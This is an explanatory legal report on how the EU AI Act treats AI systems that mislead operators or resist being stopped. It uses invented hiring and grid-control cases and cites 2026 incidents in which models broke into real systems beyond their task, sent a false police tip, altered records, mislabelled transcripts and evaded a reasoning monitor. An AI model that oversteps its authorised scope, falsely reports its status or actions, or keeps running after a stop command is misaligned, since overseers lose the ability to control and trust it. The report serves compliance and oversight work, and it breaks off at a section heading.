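# When an AI system misleads its operators or resists being stopped: non-conformity, corrective action and incident reporting under the EU AI Act

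## The rules, who must follow them, and two cases to test them on

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages, the last at the end of 2030. Its most detailed duties concern AI systems that it classifies as high-risk because their use, for example in hiring or running an electricity network, can endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. People must be able to oversee such a system while it runs, override its output and stop it. The company behind it must report serious incidents to a public authority.

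Oversight fails when an AI system misleads its operators about what it is doing or keeps running after someone tries to stop it. The Act has no term for this, so this report uses *oversight-undermining behaviour* to mean conduct of an AI system that leaves the people overseeing it less able to know what it does, override it or stop it. The definition covers any cause, including a programming error or behaviour learned in training. Such conduct poses a legal difficulty because the Act defines a serious incident by harm that has already occurred, but a stop button that doesn't work is dangerous before anyone is hurt.

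The Act took its present form in July 2026, when the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", changed many of its starting dates and some of its substance.

### A product-safety law

The Act follows the pattern of EU law on toys, lifts and medical devices. The manufacturer must show before sale that the product meets the legal requirements, monitor how it performs afterwards, and repair or withdraw it if it falls short. Most of the duties therefore depend on the state of the product, and a company can breach them without wronging anyone.

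The main duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under their own name. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must ensure it meets the essential requirements in Articles 8 to 15, which include risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. The provider must also write the technical documentation, set up a quality management system and carry out a conformity assessment, which is a documented check of the system against the requirements. For most stand-alone systems, the provider does this check itself. Independent testing organisations, which the Act calls notified bodies, are involved mainly for biometric systems and for products such as medical devices whose own safety law already requires them.

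Once the system is in use, the provider must keep collecting and reviewing data on its performance (post-market monitoring, Article 72), take corrective action if the system does not conform (Article 20) and report serious incidents (Article 73).

A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority in a professional capacity, such as an employer that buys a hiring tool. Under Article 26, deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the competence and authority for it, keep the logs under their control, and tell the provider when something goes wrong. Under Article 25, a deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. The first provider then no longer holds that role, but A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on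 AI* (2026) explains that it must now cooperate with the new provider, hand over documentation and disclose the system's known limitations. Those limitations could matter a good deal to someone tracing a broken override through a chain of suppliers.

The market surveillance authority is the national body that enforces the Act for AI systems. It can demand documents, examine a system, and order its correction or withdrawal. It also receives the incident reports. For some systems built on general-purpose AI models, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, takes on this role instead.

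### Which systems are high-risk

Article 6 sets out two ways an AI system can be classed as high-risk. The first applies if the system is a product covered by one of the EU product laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and the product needs a third-party conformity assessment. The second applies to uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes (Arthur Cox, 2026). The list includes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates, software that scores people's creditworthiness, and safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

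Under Article 6(3), a system on the Annex III list is not considered high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must document this assessment and register the system. The exception never applies to a system that profiles people.

Whether an AI system used in electricity supply counts as high-risk depends on whether it is a "safety component", a term the 2026 amendment narrowed. A component now fulfils a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce dangers to people's health and safety or to property. The new Article 6(1a), in the text that the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, excludes software used only for non-safety aspects of functions such as performance optimisation, efficiency or automation. Article 6(1b) brings back any system whose failure would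 endanger health and safety. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) notes that the same concept governs the critical-infrastructure entry in Annex III. A company that markets its grid software as a way to save money therefore still has to work out whether a failure of that software would endanger health and safety.

### Three questions, each with its own test

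Someone who has just watched a system ignore a stop command is likely to ask whether this is "an incident". Under the Act, that is three separate questions, which can have different answers.

One test is non-conformity. A system is non-conforming if it does not meet the requirements of the Act, whether or not it causes harm. A system whose override function does not work as Article 14 requires is non-conforming from the day it leaves the provider, even if nobody ever uses the override.

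Another question is whether the system presents a risk under Article 79(1), meaning that it could harm health, safety or fundamental rights beyond what is acceptable. Answering it requires a judgement about future harm. A high-risk system can present a risk even if it complies with the Act, and Article 82 allows an authority to demand measures against such a system.

The last question is whether a serious incident has taken place, which Article 3(49) defines as an incident or malfunctioning that directly or indirectly leads to one of four listed harms. The harm must have happened, so even a bad failure doesn't count if it causes none of the four. A system can also meet every requirement and still be involved in a death.

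The consequences differ too. Non-conformity means the provider must correct the system or take it out of use, a risk requires an investigation and a notice to the authority, and a serious incident starts the reporting deadlines in Article 73.

### When the duties start

The original Act would have applied most of its high-risk rules from 2 August 2026. The technical standards were late, however, and so were the national authorities, and Parliament and Council moved the dates. These are the ones that matter for a system that misleads its operators or resists being stopped:

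| Provisions | Subject | Starting date |
|---|---|---|
| Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, for Annex III systems | Classification, essential requirements, duties of providers and deployers, corrective action | 2 December 2027 |
| The same Sections, for Annex I systems | As above | 2 August 2028 |
| Articles 72, 73 and 79 (Chapter IX) | Monitoring, incident reports, systems presenting a risk | 2 August 2026, going by Article 113 alone |
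| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | Compliance with the Act's requirements and obligations | by 2 August 2030 |

The first two rows make clear that, until December 2027 at the earliest, no provider has to meet the essential requirements or take corrective action under Article 20, and no deployer has the duties in Article 26.

The third row leaves it unclear whether the reporting duty in Article 73 binds anyone before Article 6 applies. Article 113 sets 2 August 2026 as the general starting date, and Chapter IX, which contains Article 73, is not among the exceptions it lists. But Article 73 binds "providers of high-risk AI systems", and only Article 6 determines which systems those are. Article 6 is in Section 1 of Chapter III, so it does not apply yet.

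A literal reader can make a fair case that it does. Parliament and the Council chose which Sections to postpone and did not include Chapter IX. White & Case observe that the deferral covers only Chapter III and leaves other obligations relevant to high-risk systems in place, though they chiefly mean the transparency rules. The Future of Life Institute's *The AI Act* records that the original timetable postponed Article 6(1), the Annex I route, together with "the corresponding obligations". The amended Article 113 lacks that phrase, so a lawyer could infer that obligations outside Chapter III now follow their own timetable. The amended text also refers elsewhere to "high-risk AI systems" already on the market before Chapter III applies, as if they could be identified without Article 6.

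The Commission took the opposite view while the amendment was still a proposal. It addressed this side effect in its slides for a meeting with national delegations on 15 December 2025, which became the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII* (2025). The Commission answered that no AI system counts as high-risk while Article 6 does not apply, and that duties outside the postponed Sections may formally apply but have no practical effect because nobody is yet subject to them. Its example was Article 86, on the right to an explanation, which the European Commission's *Article 86* places in Chapter IX, alongside Articles 72, 73 and 79. Slides do not bind a court, and these described a draft in which the dates depended on a later Commission decision, but the final law also postpones Article 6 without postponing Chapter IX.

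At least one public authority, Latvia's central bank (Latvijas Banka), takes the same approach. Its *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* give 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 as the starting dates for serious-incident reporting itself.

Two features of the text support this view. First, under the original Act, the reporting duty for Annex I systems would have begun in August 2027, along with the rest of their "corresponding obligations". On the literal reading, Article 73 has applied to them since August 2026, so a law that Parliament and Council passed to give companies more time would have brought this duty forward by a year. Second, the Commission's guidance on post-market monitoring plans is due by 2 September 2027. That is a sensible three months before the Annex III rules start, but thirteen months after Article 72 would have started on the literal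 reading.

Under the amended Article 111(2), the rule for older systems, the whole Act apart from the prohibitions in Article 5 applies to operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before Chapter III's date of application only if the design of those systems changes significantly from that date on. Every high-risk system on sale in December 2026 is older than both dates. So even if Article 73 formally applies, Article 111(2) appears to exempt the providers of every system Article 73 could cover. Some doubt remains because Chapter III has no single date of application. Its section on notified bodies has applied since August 2025, and its section on standards and certificates since August 2026. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) takes the relevant date to be the new one for the class of system concerned, which is the natural reading because only the new dates are tied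 to a class of system.

The better view is that Article 73 binds no provider before 2 December 2027. No court has ruled on this, however, and a provider who faces a death or a blackout before then would be unwise to rely on it alone. Reporting early is also difficult in practice. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), written around the time the amendment took effect, only Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania had fully notified the Commission of a single point of contact, the market surveillance authority to approach about the Act. The Commission's draft guidance on Article 73, opened for consultation on 26 September 2025, was not yet final either (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025).

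Article 79, by contrast, can operate without Article 6, because its first paragraph covers AI systems presenting a risk and doesn't mention the high-risk class. An authority that has reason to worry about a system can already open an evaluation, although few requirements are currently in force to measure the system against.

### Older systems and machinery

Article 111(2) will still matter long after 2027 because it applies by type and model. Cooley (2026) explains that if a provider lawfully placed one unit of a model on the market before the cut-off, it may keep selling units of that model without new obligations, as long as the design stays materially the same. A hiring tool first sold in November 2027 could therefore still be on sale in 2030 with no duty under the Act to give its users a working override. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

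A "significant change" in design ends the exemption. Recital 177 of the original Act treats this as equivalent in substance to a "substantial modification", which the Act defines partly by what the provider foresaw in the first conformity assessment. An older system may never have had that assessment, so it is unclear how the definition applies to it. Providers who rewrite a faulty override in an exempt product will have to decide how it applies.

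The 2026 amendment moved the EU's Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of Annex I, which already covered aviation, rail and motor vehicles. Almost none of the Act applies directly to AI systems in Section B products, and Articles 20, 72 and 73 are among the provisions that do not. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to machinery law, including counterparts to Articles 72 and 73, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The Machinery Regulation is therefore the first law to consult when a factory robot ignores its stop command.

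### Two invented cases

The following two cases are fictional and take place in the spring of 2028. Both systems first went on sale in January 2028, after the Annex III rules had begun to apply, and the deployers are private companies, so neither the timing puzzle nor the exemption for older systems affects these cases.

**The recruitment case.** A software company sells a tool that ranks job applicants, and a retail chain uses it to hire staff for its shops. The provider has classified the tool as high-risk under the employment heading of Annex III. Recruiters can override the ranking by moving an applicant up or down, and after each override the screen shows a message confirming that the change was applied. Over six weeks, the recruiters enter 400 overrides. In 60 of them, the message appears but the ranking does not change. Nobody yet knows why, or what happened to the applicants concerned.

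**The grid case.** Another company sells a controller that shifts and sheds electricity load to keep lines and transformers from overloading. The provider has classified it as a safety component under the critical-infrastructure heading of Annex III. A regional network company runs it from a staffed control room. One afternoon an operator gives the stop command, and the controller's status display changes to "stopped". The controller keeps sending load commands for 11 minutes, until an operator cuts it off by hand. No outage follows, and nobody reports an injury or damaged equipment. The reason the controller kept sending commands is unknown.

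## Establishing what the system did

In both invented cases, people have so far seen only that the display did not match what happened. The recruiters' screen confirmed 60 changes that never reached the ranking, and the grid operator's display read "stopped" while load commands kept going out. Before anyone can apply the Act's tests, the provider and the deployer have to work out what the system did, how often, under what conditions and, as far as possible, why.

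### Possible causes

Very different faults can look the same to the person at the screen. These are the main candidates, with one way each could arise in the two cases:

| Cause | Recruitment case | Grid case |
|---|---|---|
| Interface fault | The screen confirms the recruiter's click, but the change fails to save | The display changes to "stopped" when the operator sends the command, whether or not it arrives |
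| Ordinary model error | The model re-scores the applicant and overwrites the recruiter's change | The controller misreads the command as applying to a single line |
| Operator mistake | Recruiters edit an archived copy of the list | The operator stops one of two parallel units, and the other carries on |
| Outside tampering | Someone with stolen credentials restores the old order | An intruder blocks the stop command |
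| Pursuit of the task | The model has learned to restore the order that it predicts will produce the best hires | The controller has learned that lines overload when it stops, and keeps working |

A system can resist interruption in pursuit of its task without malice or anything like a plan. Training rewards a system for results, and if interruptions usually make the results worse, training can favour behaviour that gets around them. But the system must also have the means to do so. A model that only produces scores, for example, can't edit the ranking to put an applicant back in their old place. An easy first step is therefore to check which parts of the software can write to the ranking or send load commands, since this may rule out the cause altogether.

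Causes also combine, as they did in the best-documented recent examples, which come from tests of general-purpose models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed in July that the company's Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The test instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic first regarded the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models mistook real targets for part of a simulation. It withdrew that diagnosis in a September assessment, which also added a fourth incident. The new assessment concluded that the models' reasoning had leaned towards treating the internet as simulated despite considerable evidence that it was real, and that the models had pursued their task recklessly.

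Another test suggests that the misconfiguration does not fully explain what happened. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, deliberately gave one of the same models, Claude Mythos 5, internet access (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). The model still went beyond the scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026). An investigator who finds a faulty status display should likewise keep looking for other causes.

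### Telling the causes apart

Repeating the event on a copy of the system shows how often it happens, but a few repeats can mislead. In the recruitment case, 15% of overrides failed. If they fail at random, ten test overrides will all succeed about one time in five (0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.20). In the British test, where the rate was about 21%, five runs would have missed the behaviour about three times in ten. As a rule of thumb, if a system passes *n* independent trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. After a hundred successful stops, a controller could therefore still fail to respond to about one stop command in 33.

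Changing the conditions between trials helps to identify the cause. In its September assessment, Anthropic re-ran models from a chosen point in the record of an incident, after editing the evidence they could see. Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead with its attack much less often when the edited record contained clues that the attack was unauthorised. Mythos 5 continued even when the edits made it clearer that the environment was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A third model had stopped by itself in the original incident once it recognised that its target was real, but it continued in most of the re-runs, so the original good outcome may well have been luck.

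The equivalent test for the grid controller is to send stop commands both when the network is quiet and when a line is close to overload. A simple display fault should appear about equally often in both conditions. If the controller stops at once on a quiet network but keeps running when a line is close to overload, its task probably affects whether it stops. That still doesn't prove learned behaviour, because the controller may have been working through a queue of commands, and queues are longer on a busy network. The engineers would next check whether the commands from those 11 minutes responded to measurements taken after the stop command. If they did, the controller was still calculating, and the remaining question is whether the stop command ever reached it.

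Errors that mostly favour finishing the task are also evidence that a system is pursuing it at the expense of oversight, because random faults would not consistently favour one outcome. Anthropic found a pattern of this kind when it showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from the incident one at a time, without the preceding context. The fresh copies were much more likely to interpret those outputs as signs of a real system than the model had been during its task.

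In the recruitment case, every failed override leaves the tool's own ranking in place, so the direction of the 60 failures does not show what caused them. It is more useful to compare them with the 340 overrides that worked. If the failures cluster on the changes that departed furthest from the tool's predictions, a random saving error becomes unlikely. If they cluster on one shop's computers, a fault in the surrounding software or network is the better guess.

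All these comparisons need at least one record that the system did not produce. Substation equipment can show which load commands arrived and when. The retail chain's invitations to applicants can show which ranking its staff used.

### What the logs must contain

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification. They must also support the provider's post-market monitoring and the deployer's monitoring of the system in use. The Article lists minimum contents, such as the start and end time of each use, only for remote biometric identification.

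On a plain reading, the Article covers stop commands and overrides even though it does not mention them, because a system that fails to carry out a stop command may well present a risk. A useful log would show the command, the time, and what the system did before and after.

Article 19 requires the provider to keep these logs, and Article 26(6) requires the same of the deployer, as far as the logs are under their control. Both must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. In the invented cases, both systems went on sale in January 2028, so by spring every log is less than six months old and should still exist. If a company discovers a silent fault after a year, the provider or deployer may already have lawfully deleted the early logs.

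Control of the logs is likely to cause more trouble. If the software company hosts the recruitment tool, the logs are probably on its servers, and the retail chain can see only what appears on its screens. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to describe, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs. It does not entitle deployers to a copy of logs that the provider holds, so a careful deployer would secure that right in the contract.

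Article 12 also doesn't require the logs to come from a source independent of the system, so a log can repeat the system's error. If the routine that changes the grid display to "stopped" also writes the log entry, a false "stopped" on the display will also appear in the log.

The problem is harder with systems that generate text, because part of the record may be the model's own account of its actions. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or reckless behaviour. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as a simulation. Newer monitors that block actions as they happen caught such behaviour reliably. Mythos 5 gave inconsistent answers when questioned afterwards, and it admitted possible harm more readily when the testers told it that no outside observer would see its replies.

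Some agents have also altered records and mislabelled transcripts in simulated deployments, according to Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog. Investigators should therefore check a system's account of its actions against meters, databases or other people's records before relying on it.

### How developers detected such behaviour in 2026

Logs help only if someone reads them in time. On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described Claude models submitting a sensitive form and working around access restrictions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents. It called most of the behaviour "persistence". Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) explains this as working around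 a restriction instead of stopping when the model can't complete a task as given.

On 18 July, while generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs 72 days later, on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police were notified nine days after that, on 7 October. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

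The company had the evidence all along, and the police could confirm it from their own records, where the tip was marked as spam. The cause is less clear because the model's instructions forbade logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive but, as Bot Mutiny notes, did not rule out submitting forms. An investigator could reasonably put part of the blame on the instructions. Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

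Even a deliberate search can miss an incident. The review behind the July disclosure used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts, but it overlooked a batch of tests that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the fourth incident, from January, only in August, while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity. The January incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months. The Act requires companies to keep logs for at least six months, so a company that deleted its logs at that point could have lost the evidence before finding the incident.

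OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model with high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its task without checking back, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). The model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within its authorised scope and the other on reporting its own actions, according to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026). Providers of high-risk systems could make the same kind of comparison by running the same override and stop tests on every version to see when an update makes oversight worse. However, such tests catch only the problems their designers think of. Anthropic acknowledged that its own pre-release testing had not warned it of misbehaviour as severe as that in the cybersecurity incidents.

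These were all general-purpose models, and most of the behaviour occurred in tests or internal use. None of the disclosures concerns a high-risk system under the Act. They show that AI systems can behave this way and that developers can take months to notice, but they don't show how often a hiring tool or a grid controller misbehaves like this. If few cases involving high-risk systems are published, that would be weak evidence that such cases are rare, because on the more persuasive interpretation no provider has to report under Article 73 before December 2027.

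### Whether the system's intention matters

The Act's tests for non-conformity, risk and serious incidents do not depend on whether a system meant to deceive anyone. Under Article 99, the size of a fine depends partly on whether the infringement was intentional or negligent, but this refers to the company's intention, not the system's.

The Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* takes the same position. It describes a malfunction as "any function of the AI system not performing as intended", or a failure to maintain the performance that the provider stated in the technical documentation. Its examples include "unexpected system behaviour". "Intended" here refers to the designer's intention. On this wording, a false confirmation or an ineffective stop command is a malfunction whether a display fault, tampering or learned behaviour caused it.

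The draft would exclude harm caused by users' wrong or unexpected use, or by their unexpected errors, so it matters whether the recruiters were editing the wrong list. An operator who relies on a false "stopped" message has not made such an error, at least on a sensible reading of the draft.

There are good reasons to leave the system's intention out of the assessment. Even with access to its models' reasoning and internal activations, Anthropic found only weak evidence that some of Mythos 5's statements did not match its internal state, and it could not identify a single root cause for the biased reasoning. A retail chain or a national authority will usually have far less information. If the duty to repair an override depended on proof of deception, a provider could delay the repair for as long as its experts disagreed, even though an innocent cause would leave the rejected applicants no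 better off.

Investigators should still record signs that the system was working around its overseers, because these help show whether the behaviour will recur and which remedy will work. Unlike a display error, which should stay fixed once corrected, learned behaviour can return in another form. If training still rewards the controller for preventing overloads regardless of the consequences, the controller may also find a way around a new stop function. A cut-off switch that the controller cannot affect is then safer than a software patch.

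Retraining may help but not be enough. In a simulated version of one cybersecurity incident, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 would take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The company suspects that changes in training explain part of the improvement, but it was unsure how well simulation results carry over to real use.

It is safest to record such signs as behaviour. Writing that "the controller refused to stop" can lead to a dispute about what the machine wanted. It is better to write that the controller received the stop command, continued to respond to new measurements, and sent more commands when lines were close to overload. The market surveillance authority can check each part of that description against the substations' records.

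## Judging whether the system still meets the essential requirements

Once independent records support the investigators' description of the behaviour, the provider can compare it with the essential requirements. The most relevant are Article 14 on human oversight, Article 15 on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, Article 9 on risk management, and Article 13 on the instructions for use. Failing any one of them makes the system non-conforming.

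There is little official guidance on making this judgement, so much depends on the wording of the Act. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover only whether a system is high-risk and leave the requirements to later guidelines. The *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, offers practical recommendations, but only until harmonised standards arrive. The legal commentary *Human oversight of AI systems*, from In Principle, notes that the Act clearly requires human oversight but is less clear about the specific duties.

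Both invented systems are on the Annex III list, so all four articles apply to them in full. Providers of products under Section A of Annex I also need to check whether the Commission has limited Articles 9 to 15 for their products. The new Article 2(13), in the text that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, lets the Commission do this where product law already gives equivalent protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to adopt those rules.

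### What Article 14 enables people to do

Article 14(1) requires the provider to design and develop the system, including with suitable interface tools, so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 14 Human Oversight*).

Article 14(3) requires oversight measures that match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build them into the system, where technically feasible, or identify measures for the deployer to carry out. The grid controller has both kinds, a built-in stop command and a manual cut-off that the network company's staff can use.

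Article 14(4) then lists five things that the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". Different kinds of behaviour defeat different abilities:

| Ability | Behaviour that defeats it | Recruitment case | Grid case |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's limits and monitor it for anomalies | False status reports, hidden actions, altered records | The confirmation message hides 60 failed overrides | The display reads "stopped" while commands go out |
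| (b) Stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output | Output that looks equally certain when it is wrong | 340 true confirmations encourage recruiters to trust the 60 false ones | The display gives operators no hint that they should check it |
| (c) Interpret its output correctly | Misleading scores or explanations | Recruiters think the ranking includes their changes | No clear sign of a problem |
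| (d) Disregard, override or reverse its output | Ignoring or undoing human changes | 60 overrides have no effect | Operators cannot reverse commands that they believe have ended |
| (e) Intervene, or stop it so that it halts in a safe state | Continuing after a stop command, or halting dangerously | Not at issue | The stop command fails for 11 minutes |

False reports do the widest damage to human oversight because they keep people from monitoring the system as well as from overriding it. A recruiter who can see that an override failed can try again or call the applicant anyway, but has no reason to do either if the screen falsely confirms the change.

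Point (b) requires the least of the provider, who only has to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output without checking it. If a recruiter ignores clear warnings and approves every ranking, that may show that the retail chain's oversight is poor, but not that the tool is non-conforming.

The grid provider's best defence is in point (e), which requires a halt "in a safe state". A controller that drops all its tasks at once could leave a line overloaded, so some delay may be correct. But if the 11 minutes were a planned wind-down, the display should have read "stopping", the instructions should have given the expected duration, and the commands should have followed the wind-down plan.

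### Design duty or working oversight

Both providers supplied controls. That can be enough under the design reading of Article 14, which requires the provider to choose suitable controls, build them in and explain them, but doesn't make it responsible for each later failure. The working-oversight reading requires that people can actually oversee the system, so a control that fails does not count.

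The wording gives the design reading some support. Article 14(1) governs how providers design and develop a system, and Article 14(4) governs how they provide it to the deployer. Under Article 14(2), oversight must "aim" to prevent or minimise risks, but does not have to guarantee this. Deployers handle day-to-day oversight under Article 26. EU lawmakers have also written stricter rules when they wanted them. The 2006 Machinery Directive requires an emergency stop to be "available and operational at all times", whereas Article 14 has no requirement this absolute.

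However, the comparison with machinery proves less than it seems to. Most machines need an emergency stop, but the AI Act also covers hiring tools and credit scores, for which a stop button may be of little use. Article 14 is less specific about controls because lawmakers needed wording flexible enough to cover all these systems. This does not suggest that the controls a provider chooses are allowed to fail.

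Other parts of the text support the view that oversight must work in practice. People must be able to oversee the system "effectively" throughout the period of use. The stop procedure in Article 14(4)(e) must allow the system to come to a halt, so a button that has no effect isn't enough. Under Recital 73 of the original Act, oversight measures should also, where appropriate, guarantee that the system has built-in constraints it cannot override and that it responds to its human operator, which is almost exactly the opposite of oversight-undermining behaviour.

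Recital 37 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists "unpredictable model behaviour" among the risks that the requirements for high-risk systems address, together with bias, poor robustness and attacks by third parties. This weakens the argument a provider might make that behaviour the model learned in training falls outside the design requirements because nobody designed it. Recitals help to interpret a law but create no duties, however. This one mainly explains how the Act fits with other product laws, and it doesn't tie unpredictable behaviour to Article 14 in particular or set a failure rate.

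The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" reads more naturally as a guide to which abilities the overseers need and how strong the controls must be than as an excuse for an occasional failure, though a provider could argue for the second reading. A hiring tool may not need a stop button that works within a second, but a grid controller probably needs a quick one. Proportionality also makes the duty stricter where the risks are greater, and it is hard to think of a purpose for which a false confirmation would be appropriate.

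The grid provider has a better argument under Article 14(3), because the manual cut-off worked. If the instructions had named it as the stop procedure and the staff had practised using it, the provider could argue that the measures, taken together, were effective. It would still have to explain why the display gave the staff no reason to use the cut-off for 11 minutes.

The two sides of this dispute partly agree. A supporter of the design reading would probably accept that a stop button wired to nothing is not an oversight measure, and so that the control must work. The remaining disagreement is about how reliably. A supporter of working oversight has to accept that a provider can't answer for an operator who falls asleep. The sensible reading of Article 14 is therefore that the product's controls must do what they are supposed to do, reliably enough for the risks involved, when competent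 people follow the instructions.

*Article 14 at runtime*, a discussion on the Commission's Futurium forum, starts from the premise that providers of AI agents need evidence of oversight for each action, not only for the model. One commenter, Remy Wehrung, calls runtime oversight and accountability for design interdependent layers. The Act does not require proof for every action, but records of how the controls performed in use are the most direct evidence of whether the design works.

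### Robustness, risk management and the instructions

Even if the design reading of Article 14 prevailed, Article 15 would cover much of the same behaviour. It requires systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in all three throughout their lifetime. Systems must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, particularly those arising from interaction with people or other systems.

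This limits what a provider can blame on the customer's network. If a connection drops and the recruitment tool fails to save a change, a resilient tool would report the failure. Article 15 mentions backups and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness, and a grid controller's plan could move it to a safe state when it loses contact with the control room. The Article only requires systems to be "as resilient as possible", so a provider can still argue that no reasonable design would have survived a particular combination of faults.

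The answer may differ if someone outside tampered with the system. Under the new Article 42(3), a high-risk system counts as complying with the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 if it falls within the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, and meets the conditions in that law. Recital 19 of the 2026 amendment limits this to requirements covered by the product's declaration of conformity under that law. A grid provider in this position could argue that its system meets the cybersecurity requirements even after an intrusion, but the rule doesn't cover robustness or human oversight.

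Article 9 concerns the provider's process. The provider must identify and reduce the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Before sale, it must also test the system against predefined metrics and probabilistic thresholds that suit the system's purpose. A provider that never tested whether overrides reached the ranking has probably breached Article 9, whatever caused the 60 failures. But even a provider with excellent risk management can produce a non-conforming system.

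A stop command that fails to arrive is an obvious hazard in any control system, and the test for it is the same whatever the cause. A provider therefore cannot easily excuse the failure by saying it could not have foreseen a model learning to work around its overseers. Learned behaviour is also becoming harder to call unforeseeable after the disclosures of 2026, at least for systems built on models that can plan and act. A provider can foresee that a model may behave unpredictably without predicting exactly what it will do. After an incident, foreseeability no longer matters, because Article 9 requires the provider to feed post-market monitoring data back into its risk assessment, so the risk is then known.

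Article 13 requires instructions for use that are complete, correct and clear. They must describe the oversight measures, the levels of accuracy and robustness that deployers can expect, and known or foreseeable circumstances that could create risks. If the provider wrote in the recruitment tool's instructions that a confirmed override has taken effect, that statement was wrong for 15% of the overrides in this case, and the provider can be in breach even if it believed the statement was true.

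Adding a warning that overrides sometimes fail might correct the instructions without making the tool conform. Article 9(5) requires the provider first to eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible, and to inform deployers in addition. A warning would be a poor substitute for a design fix here, because making the confirmation message wait until the database has saved the change is ordinary software engineering.

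### One failure or a failure rate

The Act sets no maximum failure rate for a stop command. But Article 9 refers to probabilistic thresholds, so lawmakers evidently expected some functions to fail sometimes, and a single failure does not always prove non-conformity. Whether it does depends on how often people have used the function and whether the fault is random.

The 3/*n* rule of thumb for clean test records comes from a short calculation. If the true probability of failure is *p*, the chance that *n* independent stop tests all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the upper bound:

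*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If a controller passes 3,000 stop tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.1%, or one in 1,000 stops, at 95% confidence. If 500 control rooms each stop the controller once a week, that rate would mean about 26 failures in 26,000 stop commands a year. To show a rate below one in 10,000, a provider needs about 30,000 tests without a failure.

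By the same reasoning, the strength of the evidence from one failure in use depends on how many stop commands have been sent. Say the grid provider set a threshold of one failure in 10,000 stops, and the network company has sent 20 stop commands since January. If the controller met the threshold, the chance of at least one failure in those 20 would be 0.2%, so the failure would be strong evidence that the true rate is higher. But the provider must count its other customers' commands as well. If 50 companies had each sent 20, the chance of at least one failure among them would be nearly 10%, and the failure would be much weaker evidence.

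An average can also hide failures in the condition that matters. Of 3,000 clean tests, perhaps only 30 took place when a line was close to overload. The upper bound on the failure rate in that situation is about 10%, compared with 0.1% across all the tests. If the controller always ignores the stop command near overload, its average record is weak evidence of its safety, because operators are especially likely to need the command then.

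Some faults can be established without statistics. A display that changes to "stopped" as soon as someone presses the button, without waiting for the controller to confirm, is badly designed even when the controller does stop. One failure reveals the fault, and an engineer can confirm it by reading the code.

### When tests do not resemble use

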